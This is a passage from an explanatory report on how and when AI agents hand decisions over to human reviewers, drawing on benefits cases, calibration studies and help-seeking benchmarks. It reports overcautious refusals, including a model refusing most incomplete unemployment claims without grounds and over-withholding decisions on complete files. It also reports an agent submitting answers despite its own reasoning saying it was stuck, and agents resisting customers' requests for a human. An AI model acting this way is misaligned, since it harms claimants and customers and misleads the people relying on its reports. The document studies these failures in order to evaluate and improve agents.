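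An agent could summarize the case for the reviewer, but the summary may sway the reviewer's judgment, as wrong advice did in Agudo and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments tested recommendations, so applying their results to handover summaries is an inference. A summary also limits what the reviewer sees. For example, "Claimant disputes the amount" is accurate but leaves out that she stopped working in April. An agent that has misunderstood a case will probably also leave out the detail that would reveal the mistake.

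As in an appeal, the reviewer should therefore record a provisional view before seeing the agent's proposed answer. A summary can still help if each statement links to its source document. Reviews done this way take longer, but if the cost of each rises from €8 to €12, the threshold in the original example falls from 96% to 94%. That small change is worth accepting for a review that is independent of the agent.

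### A disputed overpayment

Suppose a benefits agency's AI agent concludes that a café worker was overpaid by €1,200 and prepares to deduct €100 a month from her benefit. It has her total wages for the quarter but not the weeks she earned them, so it has spread the total evenly, as MiDAS and Robodebt did. She replies that she worked only for the first four weeks, that her rent is due, and that she wants to speak to someone.

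A review costs €30, and the agency estimates that wrongly recovering the debt would do €1,500 of harm. Its officials are right in 95% of such cases once they have spoken to the claimant. On confidence alone, the agent should hand over the case if its chance of being right is below 93% (95% minus 30 ÷ 1,500). It has been right in 97% of similar cases, so by this test it should go ahead without a review.

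That 97% is misleading for this claimant, whose wages are irregular. Of 1,000 similar cases, 900 involved steady wages, and the agent was right in 891 of them. The other 100 involved irregular wages, and it was right in only 79. Its chance of being right about this claimant is therefore closer to 79%, so going ahead would cost €315 on average, compared with €105 for handing the case over. An agency would not know this unless it had measured the agent's accuracy separately for the two groups.

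The triggers work without that knowledge because she has asked for a person, she may miss her rent, and the agent does not know her weekly wages. If the agency has also barred the agent from making deductions without approval, the agent could not take the money even if it ignored her message.

The agent should hand the case over now, before the first deduction, and the agency should suspend recovery until an official decides. Meanwhile, the agent can search for weekly payroll data and, if it finds any, withdraw its question about her wages. It should not withdraw her request to speak to someone, because only she can do that.

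The official reads her message, the wage record and a note that the weekly figures are missing before seeing the agent's €1,200 calculation. The official then calls the café and confirms that she stopped work after four weeks, but learns that she forgot to report one shift, so she owes €60. The official corrects the debt, agrees a repayment date after her rent is due, and reports the averaging fault so that the agency can check the other claimants with irregular wages, including those who haven't complained.

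## How well AI agents judge when to hand over

Fixed triggers would send the café worker's case to an official. Without them, an agent has to judge for itself when it is likely to be wrong or lacks a fact it needs. Models tested up to early 2026 were often bad at this. The newest models do much better on coding tasks, but the best test on benefit claims covers only older ones.

### Each model has its own threshold

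DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost threshold, also tested eight language models on situations from large records of human decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, a lender would approve a loan, or readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human.

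In most runs the model also saw a hint about how reliable the prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly handing over to mostly acting. The last column of the table applies the cost threshold in reverse to show how bad an error would have to be for that switching point to be right.

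| Model | Accuracy at which it switches to acting | Cost of an error that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 to 13 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A figure over 100% means that, on the researchers' straight-line estimate, the model would hand over more than half of its decisions even if it were always right.

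None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models how to weigh the effort of a review against the harm of an error. But an organisation could change its policy on handing over without knowing it, just by switching models. If it replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, a larger model from the same company, its agent would start acting on predictions that are barely better than chance. Size doesn't reliably predict how cautious a model will be, since the larger of the two Qwen models was the more cautious.

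The researchers removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed over. If a model handed over as rarely as it had when the hint was 90%, they inferred an estimate of about 90%. On this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

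GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy looked well calibrated on average, at 80% compared with an actual accuracy of 78%. But the average hid estimates that were as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

The study measures accuracy as agreement with what people decided. A model that predicts a lender's refusal is scored as correct even if the lender should have approved the loan, so the study cannot show whether agents recognise an unfair decision.

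### What stating the costs changes

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as a handover, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and handing over.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
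| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because, although its predictions improved, it handed over less often. It did better only when it was also told the costs. GPT-5-mini benefited from either reasoning or being told the costs, possibly because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight, although the hint gave it the accuracy figure it needed.

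Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in its training.

The near-perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had learned to do a calculation with numbers it was given. When it wasn't given an accuracy figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time across a range of costs, because when an error costs 50 times as much as a review, almost any estimate leads to the same choice. When an error cost four times as much as a review, it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. An agency that wants that near-perfect result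 would have to measure its agent's accuracy for each kind of case, such as claims from people with irregular wages, and give the agent the figure.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent can also go wrong because it does not notice that it lacks a fact. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half involving database queries. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, put three to five gaps in each task. One query, for example, asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop has to be. Other tasks contain contradictory instructions. The agent can ask a simulated human for help. This is another language model, which gives the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps.

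The main score, Ask-F1, combines two rates. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that finds the same four gaps with five questions scores 80%. The formula weights precision and recall equally, which suits a programmer who dislikes interruptions. It may suit a benefits claimant less well, because a needless question may take a few minutes to answer, while a missed gap may leave them unable to pay the rent.

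The next table shows the share of tasks that each model solved when it was given all the information and when it had to ask for what was missing. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: all supplied | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: all supplied | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
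| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The fall in solved tasks somewhat exaggerates how bad the models' judgement was, because an agent must close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. But even the best of these models asked about only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 36% in the software tasks. Allowing three attempts also makes the models look better than they should, since a claimant normally gets one decision.

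Most gaps were not visible at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had only the description of a database task, and 61% when it could explore the database. An agency that checks for missing facts only when a case arrives would therefore probably miss many of them.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected gaps more often but did not always act on them. In 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the user wanted, its written reasoning stated that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. Better detection would do little to prevent such failures, but a fixed rule that blocks the submission might prevent them.

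Trinh and colleagues found that training can improve this judgement. They rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it slightly for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. They tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

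### Newer models score far higher

The ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page has changed a lot since the paper appeared in April 2026. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error are more than four points, so these three are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32.

The ranking's scores are unlabelled, but they are almost certainly the percentage of tasks solved. GPT-5.4 scores 9.67, close to the average of its two results in the paper (9.3%) and far below its Ask-F1 of about 34%. But Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.33, up from an average of about 24% in the paper, so Scale may have changed how it runs the test. It is safer to compare models within the current ranking, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6. The top model now solves about as many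 tasks when it has to ask for information as Claude Opus 4.6 solved in the paper when it was given all the information.

That is a large improvement in finding what is missing. It is unclear whether the newer models have also learned when a question is unnecessary, because asking 50 questions does not lower a model's score, which is the share of tasks it solves. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so some developers may have trained their models on them.

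In ordinary use, coding agents do stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones.

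Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that stopped at random, only more often in long tasks, could produce the same figures. The reasons for the interruptions are more informative. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and the agent should presumably have asked in some of those cases.

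### Unemployment claims with a missing fact

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, ran a similar test on public benefits. With help from Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance and left out at least one essential fact from 56% of them. In one case, a worker quits after the employer cuts the hourly rate from $35 to $25. The worker's eligibility depends partly on whether they objected to the cut. The file does not mention this, so the correct response is to hold off and ask.

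Four AI systems received the relevant law and the department's guidance. They decided 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but on average they held off deciding in only 15% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant.

The instructions partly explain this result. The researchers asked the systems for a "clear determination" and did not mention the option of withholding a decision. When they told the systems to withhold one if critical information was missing, GPT-5.2 did so in 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%. But it also became too cautious, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still decided more than half of the incomplete cases.

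A checklist worked better than a general instruction. Before deciding, the system had to list everything the law requires, look for each item in the file, and review whether anything still missing could change the outcome. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 89% of both complete and incomplete cases correctly. Without it, the model had held off in 8% of the incomplete cases, so the procedure can greatly affect how often the same model decides too early.

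The table applies these rates to an invented agency with 1,000 files, 100 of them incomplete.

| System | Incomplete files decided too early, of 100 | Complete files not decided correctly, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 70 | 135 |
| GPT-5.2, told to hold off when facts are missing | 10 | 288 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the checklist | 11 | 99 |

The instruction to hold off prevents 60 premature decisions but leaves 153 more complete files undecided or wrongly decided. In an office with a backlog, those claimants would wait for a review they did not need.

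Afane and colleagues tested the models on files with some facts simply removed, whereas in real files the employer and claimant often give conflicting accounts. The models were also about a year behind the current ones, which might well do better without a checklist.

### Transfers in customer service

An agent should sometimes hand over because of what the customer says, whatever it knows about the case. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A second AI component directs customers elsewhere, such as to a specialist phone line, if they want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability. In the bank's own tests, more than 90% of handovers were warranted (precision), and the agent made more than 90% of those that were needed (recall).

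The test used set trigger phrases, so it gives little evidence of whether the agent would recognise a frightened customer who writes calmly. The precision figure also depends on what share of the test chats needed a handover. Suppose half of them did, and the agent judged 90% of both kinds correctly. If 5% of real customers need a handover, in 1,000 chats the agent would transfer 45 of the 50 who need it and 95 of the 950 who don't, so only about a third of its handovers would be warranted. The bank might reasonably accept that to avoid missing a fraud victim, but its phone line would get nearly three times as many calls as it would expect from the test figure.

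*SupportAgentBench*, a test of 162 customer service cases by the company Adelante, counts both the necessary handovers an agent misses and the needless ones it makes. The strongest model overall in July 2026 made every necessary handover. Adelante found that 24 models solved problems at similar rates but differed sharply in judging when to hand over, so a firm cannot choose an agent on its solution rate alone.

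Tests disagree about what an agent should do when a customer asks for a human. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed, then insists on a supervisor. The agent identifies that the airline's policy forbids a refund but transfers the customer, and *XYEval* treats the transfer as giving in to an aggressive user. Spain's customer service law, which covers passenger transport, would require an airline to provide the transfer. In examples from *MM-tau-p²* (2026), an AI judge counts a task as not fully resolved because the customer needed a transfer to a human. Training an agent to do well on such tests could teach it to resist requests for a human, much as a containment target encourages managers to hide the option.

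No published test seems to measure how often current agents refuse or delay a transfer a customer has requested. The nearest evidence is a study by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. Its testers posed as customers of large companies, and when an automated chat failed, a transfer to a human worked only 10% of the time, according to IT Brief. Many of the chatbots were older systems, and some transfers may have failed because nobody was on duty. A proper test would also record how long the customer waited for the transfer, since late handovers had the worst results in the Alibaba experiment.

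### When the mistake harms someone else

In both the coding and unemployment tests, models gave confident answers without the facts they needed. The coding results are therefore relevant to benefits decisions, at least as a warning. The recent improvement on coding tasks is weaker evidence that agents have become safe for claimants.

A programmer who gives an agent a vague instruction usually knows the missing fact, wants the right result and suffers if the agent guesses wrong. The programmer can also run the code to see whether it works. In a benefits office, the agent works for the agency, but the claimant knows the missing fact and is harmed by a wrong guess. A wrong refusal looks like a correct one in the agency's records unless the claimant appeals. Anthropic notes, in discussing its own data, that software is unusually easy to test, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or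 finance may take considerable effort.

The coding test also makes asking for missing information easier than it would be in an office, because the simulated human is always available and each gap has one correct answer. In an office, a claimant may not reply for a week, and her former employer may then contradict her.

Training an agent to weigh the cost of review against the cost of error does not protect the claimant if the agency counts only its own costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not test this situation, because in their model the same person bears both costs.

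Results can differ widely even between two technical fields. Claude Opus 4.6 had an Ask-F1 of 57.5% on database tasks but 29.9% on software tasks. An agency should therefore test an agent on its own closed cases, with some facts removed and some claimants asking for a person. It should count missed and needless handovers separately, check the results for groups such as people with irregular wages, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.
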